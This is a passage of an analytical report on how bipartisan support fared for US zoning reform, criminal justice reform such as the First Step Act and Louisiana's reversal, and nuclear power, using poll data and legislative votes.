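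This episode is a weaker test of a president's influence than it looks. Members voted while everyone still expected Trump to sign, so no Republican had to defy him on the floor, and his quarrel was with the Senate over a different bill. His attack on zoning reform in 2020 is a better test. After Senator Cory Booker and Representative Jim Clyburn introduced a housing bill, he accused Democrats of wanting to abolish the suburbs. Republican states passed reforms anyway, first Montana three years later and then Texas and Idaho, which suggests that a president's opposition isn't enough to fix his party's position. In March 2026 Trump issued an order encouraging states to speed up permits and to let builders who follow the rules go ahead without a discretionary review. His 2020 attack may have faded because he lost that election, or because he had aimed it at federal interference, which state Republicans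 could condemn while they loosened the rules themselves.

The law also contains no mandates on local zoning and does not override it, according to the American Planning Association's *Housing Reform*. Sequeira (2026), in *Landmark federal housing law tries to boost local building*, describes the approach as a nudge to cities, which still control most development. Republicans on the Banking Committee defended the bill in March by assuring colleagues that it left local zoning alone. Congress thus showed that a housing bill could keep both parties' support in the middle of a campaign, but the bill avoided the hardest question in housing politics, which is whether to override local zoning.

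### What voters in each party think

Pew Charitable Trusts' *Strong Support Across Partisan Lines for Policies That Boost Housing* reports a September 2023 survey of 5,051 Americans, in which eight of the ten policies tested had majority support among Republicans, Democrats and independents. In the South, the region with the most respondents, 86% of Republicans and 88% of Democrats wanted simpler and faster permits, and 77% of Republicans and 83% of Democrats would allow apartments near public transport or job centres. Letting owners and builders decide how much parking to provide had more support among Republicans than Democrats in every region, by 3 to 7 points.

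The other two policies would change existing neighbourhoods of single-family houses. Depending on the region, 64% to 66% of Democrats and 43% to 51% of Republicans would allow town houses and small apartment buildings on any residential lot. Support for allowing homes closer together with smaller yards was 55% to 62% among Democrats and 37% to 44% among Republicans. *How Partisanship in Cities Influences Housing Policy* (de Benedictis-Kessner, Jones and Warshaw, 2023) found a similar divide. In its November 2021 survey of 2,212 people, 68% of Democrats and 48% of Republicans said cities should allow apartment buildings everywhere rather than only in certain downtown neighbourhoods.

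Legislators have mostly passed housing reforms on which the partisan gap is small. Idaho's small-lot reform applies to new subdivisions, and its duplex bill failed. A 2025 Texas law allows apartments on commercial land in the state's larger cities and leaves streets of houses as they are. The important exceptions are Montana and Washington, where votes from both parties changed the rules for existing neighbourhoods to allow duplexes in Montana and fourplexes in Washington.

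People's opinions on housing reform are probably weakly held. Matthew Yglesias's Slow Boring article *Housing reform shouldn't be a super-polarized partisan issue* describes a national poll with left-leaning wording in which YIMBY ideas did badly, and another from the same pollster's firm, worded to suit conservatives, in which they did well. Yglesias infers that most people have no settled view of zoning. If so, a determined party leader could still divide them along party lines. Each survey was also taken only once, before the federal law, so they can't show whether the partisan gap has widened as attention has grown.

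### Where party still matters

Some state votes have split almost completely along party lines. In 2025, Connecticut's legislature passed a zoning bill that every Republican opposed. A 2026 Virginia bill to let churches build affordable housing on their land got one Republican vote in the Senate and two in the House. However, a pastor who campaigned for the bill said that its coalition included conservative groups and had met more resistance from Democrats. In New York City, all five Republicans on the council opposed a large rezoning plan in December 2024. Even in Washington State, usually a model of agreement, Republican support for the same bill differed sharply between chambers. When the legislature capped parking requirements in 2025, 13 of the 19 Republican senators voted yes, but only 7 of the 39 Republicans in the House did.

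Slow Boring's *Blue state Republicans are the problem* offers an explanation for the pattern in the Northeast. Republicans who run a state are used to overriding its Democratic cities on issues such as the minimum wage, and overriding their zoning feels similar. The Texas law on commercial land applies only to cities of more than 150,000 people in counties of more than 300,000, which spares most suburbs. Republicans in Democratic states see the state government as the opponent, so they defend local control, even when that means defending regulation. Party clearly affects these votes, but its effect on Republicans reverses depending on who governs the state, so someone's position on zoning is still little guide to their party.

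Republicans in Democratic states sometimes support housing reform. In 2025, a California bill to allow denser building near public transport passed the state Senate with exactly the 21 votes it needed. Many Democrats from the Los Angeles area opposed it, but Republicans from rural districts that it would hardly affect helped it pass.

Scholars disagree about whether a mayor's party changes what gets built in a city. Cities that elect Democrats differ from cities that elect Republicans in size, land and growth, so a simple comparison would mislead. Both main studies therefore look at close elections, because a city where the Democrat barely won should resemble one where the Democrat barely lost in everything except the mayor's party.

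De Benedictis-Kessner and colleagues studied 3,248 mayoral elections from 1990 to 2022 in cities of more than 75,000 people and found that electing a Democrat led to more apartment building. The effect was concentrated in cities where the council has less power over land-use changes, and the party of council members had no detectable effect anywhere. Ferreira and Gyourko (2023), in *Does Political Partisanship Affect Housing Supply?*, put the first study's estimate at 80% more apartment permits over two or three years, with no significant change in total permits. Their own study also covers smaller places and uses permits going back to 1980. They found that Republican-led cities issued about 16% more permits for their size on average, but the difference disappeared in close elections, for both apartments and houses.

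The two studies cover different cities and years, which may explain why they disagree. But neither found that the mayor's party had a clear effect on the total number of homes. A Democratic mayor in a large city may get more apartments built without noticeably increasing that total. *Local Partisan Polarization* (2026) notes that many studies of local government also find only modest effects of party on policy.

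Democratic and Republican mayors differ much more in their opinions on housing than in the permits their cities issue. In a Boston University survey of mayors, 41% of Democrats but only 5% of Republicans named restrictive zoning and permitting as a major cause of the housing crisis, according to Smart Cities Dive. That 36-point gap is wider than any in Pew's survey of the public. Yet Democratic-led cities tend to have stricter codes, according to *BU's Initiative on Cities Latest Menino Survey of Mayors Focuses on Housing*.

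### The quarrel among Democrats

People on the left argue about housing most loudly with each other. The argument has become part of a dispute over "abundance". In a 2025 book, the journalists Ezra Klein and Derek Thompson gave that name to the idea that liberal governments should make it easier to build homes, transport and clean energy. Their critics suspect that the idea mainly serves business.

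The housing version of this complaint is older than the book. In 2024, Michael Friedrich argued in The New Republic's *The Case Against YIMBYism* that encouraging private development would not solve the crisis, and that zoning reform was "neither necessary nor sufficient". Resnikoff replied in the movement's defence in *The Case Against The Case Against YIMBYism*. The YIMBYs' favourite example is now Austin, Texas. According to Pew Charitable Trusts, the city loosened its rules and added 120,000 homes between 2015 and 2024, and its median rent fell from $1,546 in 2021 to $1,296 by 2026 while the population grew. One city's rents can fall for several reasons, but these figures are hard to reconcile with the claim that private building does nothing for tenants.

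Progressives in the movement had a different worry in 2024, when the national YIMBY conference in Texas featured Gianforte, whose positions on abortion and gay rights most of the activists reject. Yglesias (2024), in *Housing reform should be bipartisan*, replied to several articles that expressed this unease. He wrote that he himself would vote against Gianforte, but that a housing organisation should honour politicians who pass housing reform, whatever else they believe. This is the usual case for a single-issue group, but Yglesias noted that it is hard to act on because most people who work for the movement are college graduates under forty who live in big cities, and many would feel more comfortable in a plainly progressive organisation.

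These quarrels make it harder for Democrats to pass housing bills, but they also keep the party from presenting zoning reform as its own. A clear victory for the abundance camp could change that. If Democrats campaigned nationally on zoning, Republican legislators would have a new reason to vote against reform. Yglesias thinks reformers would probably lose a high-profile argument between the parties, because voters tend to prefer their neighbourhoods as they are.

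### Prominent, but seldom decisive

Few people seem to choose a candidate for their views on zoning, even though housing costs are widely discussed. Jerusalem Demsas made this point in *The Atlantic* in March 2024, in an article that Legally Sociable's *Can pro-housing movements be bipartisan in a polarized era?* quotes at length. The Arizona legislature had passed a bipartisan bill to allow smaller starter homes, and the Democratic governor, Katie Hobbs, was deciding whether to sign it. Demsas judged that Hobbs was free to sign or veto it, because "no one's switching their votes over zoning policy". A former Democratic state lawmaker named Solorio, who counted himself among Arizona's leading zoning reformers, told Demsas that he would vote for Hobbs even if she turned out to be the biggest NIMBY in the state.

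Hobbs vetoed the bill. *Reason* argued that if a governor can betray housing activists and keep their votes, a president, who has much less power over zoning, has almost no electoral reason to get housing policy right. It added that Republicans who dislike new building were unlikely to reward Hobbs for the veto.

This indifference protects the coalition. A party that can't win votes by attacking zoning reform has little reason to organise against it, and a legislator who votes against their party on a duplex bill is unlikely to lose a primary over it. Voters do care about home prices, which gives politicians a reason to act, but they have no firm idea what should be done. Honorof describes their demand as "Fix housing prices, for the love of God." Politicians in both parties can respond with whichever reforms suit their own principles.

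Demsas adds that the YIMBY coalition is "barely a coalition at all". Activists work in their own states and cities, and no national group chooses their bills or slogans. Gianforte's allies in Montana can talk about property rights while Californians talk about fairness, and neither has to defend the other's argument. The coalition also has no national leader whose downfall, or endorsement of a presidential candidate, would affect everyone else.

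The drawback of staying outside party lines is that the movement can't punish anyone. Britschgi observes that without party discipline, reformers can't take any vote for granted, and each new bill needs its own majority. The federal law has the same weakness, because Congress must still appropriate the money for many of its grant programmes. The members who decide will have heard from very few voters who would change their vote over it.

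## What happened to criminal justice reform when crime became a party issue?

From the 1970s to the early 2000s, American politicians gained votes by promising longer sentences. The public believed Republicans handled crime better, an advantage political scientists call issue ownership, and Democrats tried to catch up. In 1992 Bill Clinton, then governor of Arkansas, left his presidential campaign to return to the state for the execution of a mentally disabled killer. By 2015 the mood had changed so much that Hillary Clinton devoted the first major policy speech of her presidential campaign to reducing imprisonment, and several of her Republican rivals had also publicly supported reform. In 2020 murders rose sharply, and the parties began to fight over crime again.

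### How prison reform became respectable on the right

Dagan and Teles give much of the credit for reform to circumstances the reformers did not control. Violent crime began to fall in the early 1990s. Voters took several years to notice, but by the early 2000s they had other priorities, and after September 2001 they worried more about terrorism. Democrats had passed a severe crime bill of their own in 1994, so Republicans gained less by calling them soft on crime. Republicans had also won almost complete control of state government in most of the South. They no longer needed the crime issue to beat Democrats there, and they alone had to find the money for prisons.

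Reform was also easier because no powerful group inside the Republican Party depended on long prison sentences. Police and prosecutors often objected, but they had less influence over the party than oil companies or the anti-abortion movement did.

Even so, a conservative who questioned long sentences risked looking like a traitor, and the first to take that risk had secure conservative credentials. Charles Colson, an aide to Richard Nixon, spent seven months in federal prison after the Watergate scandal. He became an evangelical Christian and in 1976 founded Prison Fellowship, a ministry to prisoners. He held strictly conservative views on abortion and gay rights. Pat Nolan, who had championed prison building as Republican leader in the California Assembly, served 25 months in prison after an FBI sting. He then ran Prison Fellowship's policy work and recruited old friends from the conservative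 movement.

Colson and Nolan were in-party messengers, people whose standing within a party lets its members adopt a position without seeming disloyal. Their method is clearest in how Grover Norquist, the anti-tax campaigner, changed his mind. In 1993 he had urged conservatives to replace the Cold War with crime as an election issue, but he kept hearing reform ideas from people he respected, such as David Keene, a former chairman of the American Conservative Union, and they persuaded him. Nolan's circle started with modest federal bills on prisoners' religious freedom, prison rape and help for people leaving prison, largely because evangelicals would care about these subjects.

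Other states copied Texas's example. In 2005 the Republican speaker of the Texas House told Jerry Madden, the new chairman of its corrections committee, not to build more prisons. Madden was a reliable conservative who knew little about the subject. He worked with John Whitmire, a Democratic state senator who had helped direct the prison building of the 1990s. Their first plan would have shortened the maximum term of probation so that officers could supervise fewer people more closely. The legislature passed it, but Governor Rick Perry vetoed it, citing prosecutors' objections.

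By 2007 the prisons were overflowing, and analysts expected 14,000 more inmates within five years. (National Affairs' *Conservatives and Criminal Justice*, a later version of the same study, puts the figure at 17,000.) Madden and Whitmire got a revised probation bill through the legislature, along with about $240 million for programmes to reduce reoffending. The money paid for addiction treatment and for short lock-ups, which let officers punish probation violations without sending people back to prison. This time Perry accepted the changes. Texas had a budget surplus and could have afforded the extra cells, but the Republicans in charge had come to think of new prisons as a waste.

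It was hard to call Texas soft on crime, and Madden and Marc Levin, an analyst at the conservative Texas Public Policy Foundation, toured other states to describe what Texas had done. In 2010 the foundation launched Right on Crime, a campaign built around a statement of conservative principles for reform. Nolan collected signatures, including those of Norquist and former House speaker Newt Gingrich. Republican legislators in states like South Carolina or Ohio could now point to these names when colleagues asked whether reform was a liberal idea. The American Legislative Exchange Council, which writes model bills for conservative state legislators, had promoted "three strikes" sentencing laws in the 1990s but now distributed reform bills instead.

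### Why liberals let conservatives take the credit

Liberals and centrists paid for much of this. Adam Gelb, who directed the work on prisons at Pew Charitable Trusts, explained the strategy to Dagan and Teles: "Conservatives hold the cards on this issue." Pew assumed that liberals would agree to reform once conservatives did, so it helped fund Nolan's and Levin's advocacy and sent Madden to speak in the states where its own experts were advising officials.

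The avowedly liberal Public Welfare Foundation gave money to Nolan's organisation and the Texas think tank. Seema Gajwani, who ran its criminal justice programme, said that the conservatives "use different words, which is what we want them to do." In 2010 the Constitution Project, a liberal activist's group, wrote to Republican candidates for governor to warn them against tough-on-crime rhetoric, with endorsements from Nolan and Keene. The left-leaning Open Society Institute ran a coalition of liberal and conservative groups in support of the Second Chance Act of 2008, which funded help for released prisoners. The institute never acted in the coalition's name, so a conservative group could join one effort and stay out of the next. The funders neither hid nor advertised their grants. Publicity might have led Republicans to see reform as a liberal cause and reject it.

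The left got only part of what it wanted from this arrangement. Open Society had developed "justice reinvestment" in the early 2000s as a way to move money from prisons into schools, clinics and parks in the neighbourhoods that most prisoners came from. Under Pew, the term came to mean moving that money into probation, drug treatment and other parts of the justice system. In 2013 a group that included leaders of the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) and the Sentencing Project said the cuts in imprisonment were too small and criticised how states were using the savings.

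Dagan and Teles doubted that other movements could repeat this success. They thought the approach suited issues that conservatives could present as limiting government, such as surveillance or military spending. They thought it unlikely to work for policies that need more regulation, taxation or spending, and concluded that on global warming a coalition within one party was the only way forward. Their judgement rests on a few cases, but they were the scholars who most admired what the prison reformers had done. In the *National Affairs* version, written during the 2016 campaign, they repeated Teles's warning about rising crime and named Donald Trump as a second danger.

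### A law with Trump's name on it

In December 2018, Trump signed the First Step Act, the coalition's largest federal law. It lets federal prisoners with a low or minimum risk of reoffending earn credits towards an early move to a halfway house or home confinement, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Senate approves bipartisan criminal justice overhaul* (2018). It also cut some compulsory sentences for repeat drug offenders. Good Morning America's *Landmark criminal justice reform bill clears Senate* reports that one minimum fell from 20 years to 15, and another from life to 25 years. The act also gave judges more freedom to go below the minimum for non-violent drug offenders. It does not apply to state prisons, which hold most American prisoners.

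The First Step Act's supporters included the ACLU, the American Conservative Union, the National Association of Evangelicals and the Fraternal Order of Police, according to the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *Justice bill supported by senators* (2018). The Senate passed it by 87 to 12. All 12 opponents were Republicans, so 76% of voting Republicans and 100% of voting Democrats supported it, a difference of 24 points. In the House, Republicans voted 182 to 36 in favour and Democrats 176 to 0, a difference of 17 points, according to Roll Call's *Key House votes in 2018* (2019). These differences are close to those on the housing law of 2026.

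Trump's support was important but came late. His son-in-law, Jared Kushner, lobbied senators for the bill. Trump endorsed it about five weeks before it passed, according to the Congressional Record's *First Step Act* (2018), and then pressed Mitch McConnell, the Republican leader in the Senate, to hold a vote. Chuck Grassley, chairman of the Judiciary Committee, argued to fellow Republicans that passing the bill would show that their president "can do something that even President Obama couldn't get done," according to the Washington Free Beacon's *Senate Passes Criminal Justice Reform Bill*.

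Frances Lee's research on presidents suggests that Trump's endorsement should have lost Democratic votes, but it lost none. Democrats had wanted shorter federal sentences for years and evidently cared more about getting them than about denying Trump a success. Republican opposition persisted, led in the Senate by Tom Cotton of Arkansas and John Kennedy of Louisiana. TheBlaze's *Vote alert* published a scorecard that listed "no" as the conservative vote.

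### Did people released under the act reoffend less?

Supporters defend the act mainly by pointing out that few people released under it have returned to crime. Bhati (2024) examined the government's figures in *First Step Act*, an analysis for the non-partisan Council on Criminal Justice. Between 2020 and January 2024, 44,673 people left federal prison under the act, and 9.7% of them were arrested again or returned to prison. The figure was 44.8% among all people who left federal prison in 2019.

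People released under the act tended to have lower risk ratings to begin with than the earlier prisoners, and many had been out for less time, so they had less opportunity to reoffend. Bhati therefore estimated the rate for earlier prisoners with similar risk ratings and a similar time since release, which came to 21.5%. Accounting for these two factors removes about two-thirds of the original 35-point difference.

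The act may not have caused the remaining 12 points either. About 54% of those released had completed at least one programme meant to prevent reoffending, and the people most determined to stay out of prison may have been the most likely to finish one. The pandemic also disrupted policing and the courts, and affected the two groups unequally. Bhati thinks the programmes alone are unlikely to have had so large an effect, and presents the estimate as a fairer comparison than the raw figures, not as an assessment of the act.

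Better evidence has been slow to arrive. GAO's *Federal Prisons* (2026), a review by Congress's audit office, found that the Bureau of Prisons lacked accurate records of who took part in its programmes, and that the Justice Department could not yet determine recidivism rates because too little time had passed. The department's duty to report to Congress on the act expired in 2025, and by March 2026 Congress had not renewed it.

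Some advocates still make the crudest comparison, between the recidivism rate of people released under the First Step Act and that of federal prisoners in general. Washington Examiner's *First steps, second terms* puts these rates at 9.8% and "50% to 80%". The data do support the narrower defence that the act cannot have caused the rise in crime after 2020. On Bhati's highest estimate, people released under it accounted for 7,097 of the roughly 26.4 million US arrests from 2020 to 2023, or about 0.03%.

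### From campaign boast to "jailbreak bill"

The FBI recorded nearly 30% more murders in 2020 than in 2019, the largest one-year increase in its records. In May 2020 a Minneapolis police officer killed George Floyd, and protests spread across the country. Some protesters demanded that cities "defund the police". Some meant moving part of the police budget to social services, while others meant abolishing the police.

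Republicans did not turn against prison reform at once. In early 2020, Trump's campaign ran a Super Bowl advertisement about Alice Marie Johnson, a non-violent drug offender whom he had released from prison (Weigel, 2023, *Donald Trump used to brag about the First Step Act*). Johnson spoke at the Republican convention that summer. Hoping to win Black voters, the campaign also ran advertisements about Joe Biden's part in the sentencing laws of the 1990s. In the vice-presidential debate that October, more than four months after the protests began and with murders already rising, Mike Pence attacked Kamala Harris from the left. He accused her of imprisoning too many Black Californians and of doing nothing to help pass the First Step Act.

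By the summer of 2023, Pence wanted "to take a step back" from the act. Ron DeSantis, the governor of Florida and Trump's main rival for the Republican nomination, called it a "jailbreak bill" and promised to seek its repeal, though he had voted for an earlier, narrower version as a congressman. The Marshall Project (2023) reports that his advisers had signaled months earlier that he should run to Trump's right on crime. Vivek Ramaswamy, another candidate, also promised repeal but blamed Biden's officials for applying the law too loosely, which let him attack the act without attacking Trump.

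Trump did not defend the First Step Act. When Fox News asked him about sentencing reform, he talked about executing drug dealers. Tim Scott appeared to be the only challenger willing to defend the law. Doug Collins, the House Republican who wrote it and who was not running, replied to DeSantis in the Washington Examiner's *I'm the Republican architect of the First Step Act*. The reformers Weigel interviewed were disappointed by the rhetoric but did not expect anyone to find 60 senators for repeal. But their alliance had weakened. The Koch network, which had worked for years to pass the law, was now spending money to defeat Trump.

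The partisan gap on drug sentences had reached 18 points by 2014. After 2020, pollsters asked more about the police. In September 2021, Pew Research Center found that 61% of Republicans and 34% of Democrats wanted more spending on police in their area, a gap of 27 points. The questions are too different to show how far the gap on criminal justice as a whole had widened. But the share of Democrats who wanted less spending on local police fell from 41% in June 2020 to 25% little more than a year later, so Democrats were not moving steadily away from Republicans.

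### Louisiana repeals its own reforms

Louisiana had the highest imprisonment rate in the country in 2017. That June its Democratic governor, John Bel Edwards, signed ten bills to lower it. The bills reduced penalties for many drug and theft offences, made parole available sooner and limited jail time for breaking probation rules. Pew Charitable Trusts' *Nation's Most Incarcerated State Chooses a New Path* (2017) lists six Republicans, two Democrats and an independent as the sponsors, and the state's district attorneys endorsed the package. Pew had staffed the task force behind the package and helped to draft the bills. It reported the state's forecast that the changes would save $262 million over ten years, of which $184 million was to go to victims' services and local programmes to reduce reoffending.

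Republican support was weaker than this list suggests. In the final state Senate vote on one bill, which reduced the extra penalties for repeat offenders, all ten Democrats who voted were in favour, while Republicans split 13 to 11 in favour, according to LegiScan's *Roll Call* (2017). The 46-point gap between the parties was almost twice the gap in the US Senate vote on the First Step Act. Jeff Landry, then Louisiana's Republican attorney general, called the changes a "reckless approach", according to Axios' *Jeff Landry looks to reverse criminal justice reforms in Louisiana* (2024).

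In 2022 Edwards vetoed an attempt to undo some of the reforms, according to LSU Reveille's *With GOP in charge, Louisiana House moves to almost completely eliminate parole*. The next year Landry ran for governor with advertisements that featured crime victims and suggested that harsher penalties would bring them relief. NCJA's *LA Gov. Seeks to Reverse Justice Reforms in Special Session* points out that the laws he was attacking had put millions of dollars into helping such victims.

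Landry won, and in February 2024 he called a special session on crime. In nine days the legislature ended most parole, limited the time prisoners could earn off their sentences and sent all 17-year-olds to adult courts. LegiScan's *Roll Call* (2024) shows that all 28 Republican senators voted for the parole bill and all 11 Democrats voted against it, a party vote difference of 100 points, the highest possible. No Republican senator was willing to vote in public for keeping parole. The two votes do not measure how many senators changed their minds, because this bill was different from the one on repeat offenders and elections had changed the Senate's membership since 2017.

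News From The States' *Louisiana special session on crime* offers an explanation that involves party control more than crime. For eight years the state had a Democratic governor and a Republican legislature, so almost anything that became law had support from both parties "by definition". Once Republicans held the governorship and large majorities in both chambers, they no longer needed Democratic votes. The 2017 package may therefore have been more a bargain under divided government than a coalition of people who already wanted the same thing. Edwards wanted fewer prisoners, and enough Republicans wanted the savings. In Texas, by contrast, Republicans chose reform while they had full control.

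### California's voters change course

California had moved further left on crime than most states. In 2014 its voters passed Proposition 47, which turned some thefts and drug offences from felonies into misdemeanours. In November 2024 they passed Proposition 36, which restored felony charges for many repeat thieves and some drug users. It also let those drug users avoid prison by completing treatment. Governor Gavin Newsom, a Democrat, opposed the measure, but several Democratic mayors supported it.

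It won about 68% of the vote, while Harris won about 58% of the state's presidential vote on the same day. Even if everyone who voted against Harris supported it, nearly half of her voters must have supported it too. Reform lost in California because many voters in both parties wanted tougher penalties. The campaign to cut Pentagon spending ended in much the same way.

### What reformers kept

Marc Levin, who helped spread the Texas reforms and now works for the Council on Criminal Justice, listed recent state reforms in Washington Monthly in April 2026. He has a stake in reform, but the laws he lists are a matter of public record. In 2025 Georgia passed a law to spare survivors of domestic violence harsh sentences for crimes connected with their abuse, and the American Legislative Exchange Council adopted it as a model for other states. Arkansas refocused probation on high-risk offenders.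 Virginia's Republican governor, Glenn Youngkin, approved bills that let people who follow the rules finish probation early. Arizona set up independent oversight of its prisons and equalized its penalties for crack and powder cocaine, and Oklahoma gave prisoners more ways to earn time off their sentences.

Several of these laws are narrow. States that once debated how many people to imprison now more often debate how to supervise them after release. Some are also spending more on solving crimes, which conservatives and liberals support for different reasons. Missouri and Texas set up grants in 2025 to help police catch more violent offenders, and Utah followed in April 2026. The Texas legislature has yet to fund its grants. These programmes partly address Reihan Salam's 2015 complaint that the coalition was neglecting violent neighbourhoods.

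In Congress, Republican John Cornyn and Democrat Cory Booker have introduced the Safer Supervision Act, which would let federal offenders earn an earlier end to their supervision. The Fraternal Order of Police supports it. Conservative and liberal groups have also kept working together. In January 2025 the American Conservative Union Foundation and the ACLU were among 14 organisations that met to draw up shared principles for reform.

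Murders, meanwhile, fell 21% in 2025, after sharp declines in each of the two previous years, according to the Council on Criminal Justice. Levin argues that reform has always done better when crime is falling, and he sees signs that reform is recovering now.

Trump has sent contradictory signals on criminal justice in his second term. He has talked of reopening Alcatraz, which closed decades ago because it cost too much. In August 2025 he declared a crime emergency in Washington, D.C., took temporary control of its police and sent in the National Guard. Guard troops later went to Memphis with the support of Tennessee's Republican governor. California and Illinois, which have Democratic governors, sued to stop him from using troops in their cities. Yet, according to Washington Monthly, his administration has applied the First Step Act more vigorously than before, and the number of federal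 prisoners fell by more than 4,000 in 2025. These changes have attracted far less attention than the disputes over troops.

### How the coalition fares on the four tests

The coalition did best in Washington. Similar shares of Republicans and Democrats voted for the First Step Act, and it has lasted through two changes of president. Its survival under Biden could be inertia. The second Trump administration's use of it is better evidence of continued support, because officials who disliked the law could have applied it slowly. The limited evidence on whether Republicans could safely support the act is mildly encouraging. Scott defended it in 2023 and now chairs the Senate Banking Committee, and Trump, who signed it, won the 2024 nomination against rivals who had campaigned against it. But Trump did not defend the law in that campaign, which is a bad sign for how safe Republicans felt supporting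 it. Congress has passed nothing comparable since 2018, so the coalition has not shown that it can win another major federal reform.

Results in Republican-led states range from continued reform in Georgia and Arkansas to complete reversal in Louisiana. Louisiana fails three of the four tests because the vote split entirely along party lines, no Republican senator dissented, and the policy did not outlast the governor who signed it. There is no good evidence from the state on the fourth test, the partisan gap among voters. The new laws in Georgia and Arkansas are too recent to judge whether they will last.

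California fails the test of durability, but it fails the others less clearly because voters of both parties turned against its earlier reform together. City policing, by contrast, never had much of a cross-party coalition, since the alliance that Colson and Nolan helped build was about prisons. According to Washington Monthly, most Democrats say policing needs major changes, while most Republicans say it needs only minor ones.

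### Crime, slogans or politicians' incentives

Rising crime is the simplest explanation for the reversals. In 2023, KTVZ linked the Republican shift to the pandemic's crime spikes. The coalition's origins also support this explanation, since reform had become possible only after crime fell. It accounts well for California but fits the timing elsewhere less well. Trump's campaign boasted about the First Step Act in the year murders rose fastest, and Republican candidates attacked the act in 2023, when murders were falling in most cities. McCann (2024), writing for a reform group in *Louisiana Legislators Are Trying to Keep People in Prison Longer*, points out that Louisiana ended parole while crime was falling.

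Louisiana's Senate split entirely along party lines on parole. Voters may have been slow to notice that crime had fallen, as they were in the 1990s, but fear of crime does not explain the split because it ought to push both parties in the same direction.

Levin puts much of the blame on radical slogans. In his view, few people ever supported abolishing the police or prisons, but the demand made it easier for opponents to treat even modest reforms as steps towards abolition. This is plausible, and Republicans did campaign in 2022 against reforms that grew out of the Floyd protests. But Landry had condemned Louisiana's reforms in 2017 and Cotton had fought the First Step Act in 2018, well before "defund the police" became a national slogan. The slogan also spread in the same year that murders rose, so their effects are hard to separate. The slogan probably helped existing opponents win over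 Republicans who had supported reform without much conviction. Levin has spent two decades promoting cautious reform to conservatives, which gives him a reason to blame the radicals.

Politicians' incentives are the explanation that best fits the sequence of events. In 2018 and 2020, the First Step Act gave Republicans an achievement that Obama had not managed, a way to appeal to Black voters and a way to attack Biden. After Biden became president, Republicans gained more by blaming him for crime. DeSantis needed an issue on which he could stand to Trump's right, and Landry needed one for his campaign. Pence's reversal between 2020 and 2023 is hard to explain otherwise, since the law had not changed and its early results gave him no reason to turn against it.

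These incentives still depended on crime, because attacking prison reform helps politicians only when voters are afraid. That is why nobody did it in 2015. Even when voters were afraid, not all politicians attacked reform. Republicans in Georgia and Arkansas had lived through the same national rise in murders and heard the same slogans as those in Louisiana, but they still passed reforms in 2025. Those reforms required much less of them than Louisiana's had in 2017.

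## How did nuclear power come to be backed by both parties?

Fifty years ago, most opposition to nuclear power in the United States came from the left. Environmentalists feared accidents and radioactive waste, and many of them had come from the movement against nuclear weapons. In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island, in Pennsylvania, partly melted down. Little radiation escaped, but the accident gave the protesters a much larger audience. Most Republicans kept supporting the industry. Utilities had begun cancelling orders before the accident because plants were costing far more than planned, so protest alone did not stop construction. The country had 111 reactors in 1990 and 94 in 2025, according to Pew Research Center's *Support for expanding nuclear power is up in both parties since 2020* (2025).

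In June 2024, however, all but one of the Democratic senators who voted supported a law meant to get more reactors approved.

### Democrats find their own reasons

Climate change was the main reason Democratic politicians came to support nuclear power. A reactor runs day and night and emits almost no carbon dioxide, and when one closes, gas plants usually replace much of its output. Nucleation Capital's *Atomic Energy Advancement Act Clears House* (2024) quotes Diana DeGette, a Colorado Democrat who co-wrote a 2024 nuclear bill, as saying that nuclear energy was "not a silver bullet" but had to be part of any plan to reach net zero emissions by 2050. President Biden made nuclear power a key part of his plan for carbon-free electricity by 2035. In 2023, as Gallup noted, his administration committed more than $1 billion to keeping existing plants open.

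Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022 added a second reason, because Russia then supplied about a quarter of the enriched uranium used in American reactors. *Carper, Capito, Whitehouse Applaud Senate Passage of Nuclear Energy Bill* (2024), from Senator Whitehouse's office, includes a joint statement calling the 2024 law a victory for both the climate and energy security.

The third reason is demand for electricity. Gallup's *Nuclear Energy Support Near Record High in U.S* reports that Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon have pledged to help expand nuclear power greatly, because their AI data centres need more electricity than other sources can provide. Technology companies have also taken an interest in restarting the undamaged reactor at Three Mile Island. New York's Democratic governor, Kathy Hochul, has discussed new plants with Trump and appeared in a video wearing a red hat that read "Make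 Nuclear Great Again," according to the Washington Examiner's *Support for nuclear power surges amid electricity price hikes* (2025). This reason may help less in elections than the other two, since many voters dislike data centres.

Republicans could support nuclear power without accepting the Democrats' reasons. Citizens for Responsible Energy Solutions, a conservative clean-energy group, praised DeGette's bill and its Republican co-author for promoting "reliable, affordable and clean power", listing the climate benefit last. Climate-minded groups such as the Nuclear Innovation Alliance supported much the same legislation because it would help cut emissions. Unions of electricians and construction workers wanted the jobs, which made it easier for Democrats from industrial states to vote yes. This is the kind of coalition Dagan described, although some Republicans, such as Senator John Barrasso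 of Wyoming, also mentioned carbon.

### What happened among voters

Support for nuclear power has grown in both parties, but whether the gap between them has narrowed or stayed the same depends on which question pollsters asked. The figures below come from the Pew and Gallup reports already mentioned and from two newer ones, Pew's *Americans’ Shifting Views on Energy Issues* (2026) and Gallup's *Less Support in U.S. for Solar, Wind Energy; More for Nuclear* (2026).

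| Question | Earlier reading | Latest reading | Partisan gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favour more nuclear plants (Pew) | 2020: Republicans 53%, Democrats 37% | 2025: Republicans 69%, Democrats 52% | From 16 points to 17 |
| Government should encourage nuclear power (Pew) | 2022: Republicans 42%, Democrats 32% | 2026: Republicans 54%, Democrats 38% | From 10 points to 16 |
| Favour using nuclear energy (Gallup) | 2023: Republicans 62%, Democrats in the forties | 2025: Republicans 74%, Democrats 46% | From at most 22 points to 28 |
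| Country should put more emphasis on nuclear power (Gallup) | 2021: Democrats 32% | 2026: Republicans 52%, Democrats 42% | Now 10 points, probably narrower than in 2021 |

Only the answers to the last question suggest that the parties are converging. On Pew's question about more plants, support grew by similar amounts in both parties, and on the other two questions Republicans pulled ahead. Gallup's 28-point gap looks large partly because that poll counted independents separately, while the other three surveys grouped people who lean towards a party with its members.

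Nuclear power still divides the parties less than any other energy source. In Gallup's 2026 poll, the gap between the parties was 59 points on wind and 49 on solar. Sex predicts someone's opinion of nuclear power better than party does. In 2025, 74% of men and 44% of women told Pew they wanted more nuclear plants, and men were more favourable than women within each party.

Democratic voters have been much slower to change than Democratic politicians. On Gallup's longest-running question, Democratic support has exceeded 50% only four times since 1994, most recently in 2012, and has never passed 54%. Carmines and Stimson would expect voters to follow their leaders only if they noticed the change and cared about it, and few people seem to care much about nuclear power. Bisconti Research's *Public Opinion 2026* (2026) calls most Americans "fence-sitters" who are only somewhat for or against it.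 Bisconti also reports that strong supporters outnumber strong opponents six to one. The ratio is nearer two to one in Gallup's 2025 figures (29% to 15%), but there too about half the public holds a mild opinion.

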